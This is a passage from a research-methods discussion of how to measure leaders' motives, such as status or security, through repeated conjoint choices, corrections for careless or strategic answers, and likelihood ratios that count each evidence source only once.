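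Clayton and colleagues recommend repeating the first choice at the end and using the rate of agreement between the two answers to correct the estimates. If each answer is wrong with probability t, the two answers agree with probability (1 − t)² + t². Agreement of 75% implies that t is about 15%. If 60% of leaders chose A, the corrected share would be (0.60 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.30), or 64%. The correction is larger for strong preferences, because careless answers shift them further towards 50%.

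Repeating the choice also helps to show what an individual leader prefers. Suppose each leader chooses between A and B five times, with slightly different numbers each time, and makes independent mistakes 15% of the time. A leader who prefers A has an 84% chance of choosing it at least four times, compared with 19% for a leader who has no preference. Four choices of A are therefore useful but not conclusive evidence that the leader prefers A.

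Asking each leader to make more choices does not increase the number of leaders in the study, however. If the 110 participants were 60 officials and 50 executives, the margin of error on a difference between the two groups would be about 19 percentage points for a single choice, so the study would probably miss a real difference of 10 points.

The correction also assumes that mistakes are random. A leader who wants to appear concerned only with security can choose B every time, and the answers will look perfectly reliable. Some researchers hope that conjoint tasks discourage this pretence, because several features change at once and the chooser can always point to another reason. Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2022), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, tested this by comparing an ordinary task with one that varied only the sensitive feature. Their findings were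 encouraging but exploratory, and depended on the choice of statistical model. Dahl, in *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, ran two studies with 7,059 people and found that the design affected conclusions about the sensitive feature.

Respondents can easily guess what the choice between A and B is testing, because only two features differ. The researchers should start with pairs in which revenue and credit also vary, and present the choice between A and B last. The pairs with more differences hide the purpose better, but each choice reveals less about any single motive.

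The agreements are also imaginary, so leaders face no consequences for misreporting which one they would choose. The researchers could offer to give each leader's choice to a mediator, who would reveal it only if the rival had chosen a compatible agreement. Their answers would then have consequences, but leaders would also have a reason to bargain instead of answering honestly.

### Which errors would remain

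| Error | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic misrepresentation | Ask about facts that documents can confirm; give choices consequences | Leaders who keep to one careful story |
| Social desirability bias | Use sealed answers and choices in which several features vary | Motives that leaders hide from themselves |
| Selection bias | Fix the list first; count and compare refusals | The unknown motives of those who refuse |
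| Not knowing one's own reasons | Compare stated reasons with choices | Influences missing from the choices, such as a flattering headline |
| Fading memory | Interview within a year about a dated event | Lost details and the effects of hindsight |
| Leading questions | Ask "why" last and let the leader mention rivals first | Leaders who guess the purpose |
| Coders' judgement | Use two independent coders and narrow categories | Assumptions that both coders share |
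| Random error | Ask everyone directly and repeat choices | Small differences between groups |

An experiment that strengthened one motive in randomly chosen participants, as Renshon's did with worry about status, could detect some influences that leaders do not recognise. It would need more participants than this study is likely to have.

### Counting each source once

Finally, the researchers would combine the interviews with documents and evidence of what the leaders did. For each decision, they should group the evidence by origin, keep only the strongest piece from each group, and multiply the likelihood ratios of pieces that could be wrong for different reasons. A leader's interview, a podcast in which the leader says the same thing, and a colleague's account of what the leader said all have one origin. A memo, a newspaper article about it, and the recollection of someone who has just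 reread the memo also share an origin.

Suppose, with invented figures, that status and security seem equally likely motives at first. The leader blames a dangerous rival, which favours security by 1.125 to 1. A memo written before the decision records worry about losing first place, which favours status by 2 to 1. The company later refuses a verified limit that would have weakened the feared rival but put a harmless company first, which favours status by 3 to 1. The odds on status are 2 × 3 / 1.125, or about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. Counting the memo, the article and the recollection separately would raise this to 96% without any new evidence.

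The memo and the refusal can count as separate evidence because they have different weaknesses. The memo's author may have been trying to impress the board, and the company may have refused the limit because it distrusted the inspectors. If the memo said that the company would refuse any such limit, the two would overlap, and researchers should give the refusal less weight.

An interviewer can also accidentally make one source depend on another. Widner recommends using details from documents to jog people's memories, but a leader who has just read a memo can no longer confirm its contents independently. The interviewer should first ask without showing the memo and record the answer, then show the memo and ask again.

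When accounts conflict, researchers should look for an explanation before choosing between them. In another of Widner's examples, one source said that work on Liberia's system for managing the Ebola response began in July 2014, while another traced the system to a meeting with the president in late August. Records supported both dates, so the president may have reconsidered the system after work had begun. Similarly, two executives who give different dates for a training decision may be describing its first approval and a later review.

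If no such explanation fits, researchers can follow a suggestion from the political scientist Andrew Bennett, relayed by Widner, to estimate each speaker's motives beforehand and weight their evidence accordingly. Finally, the researchers should repeat the calculation, leaving out one origin at a time. In the example, status remains more likely without the memo (73%) and without the refusal (64%). If leaving out any one origin reversed the result, they should report the motive as undecided.
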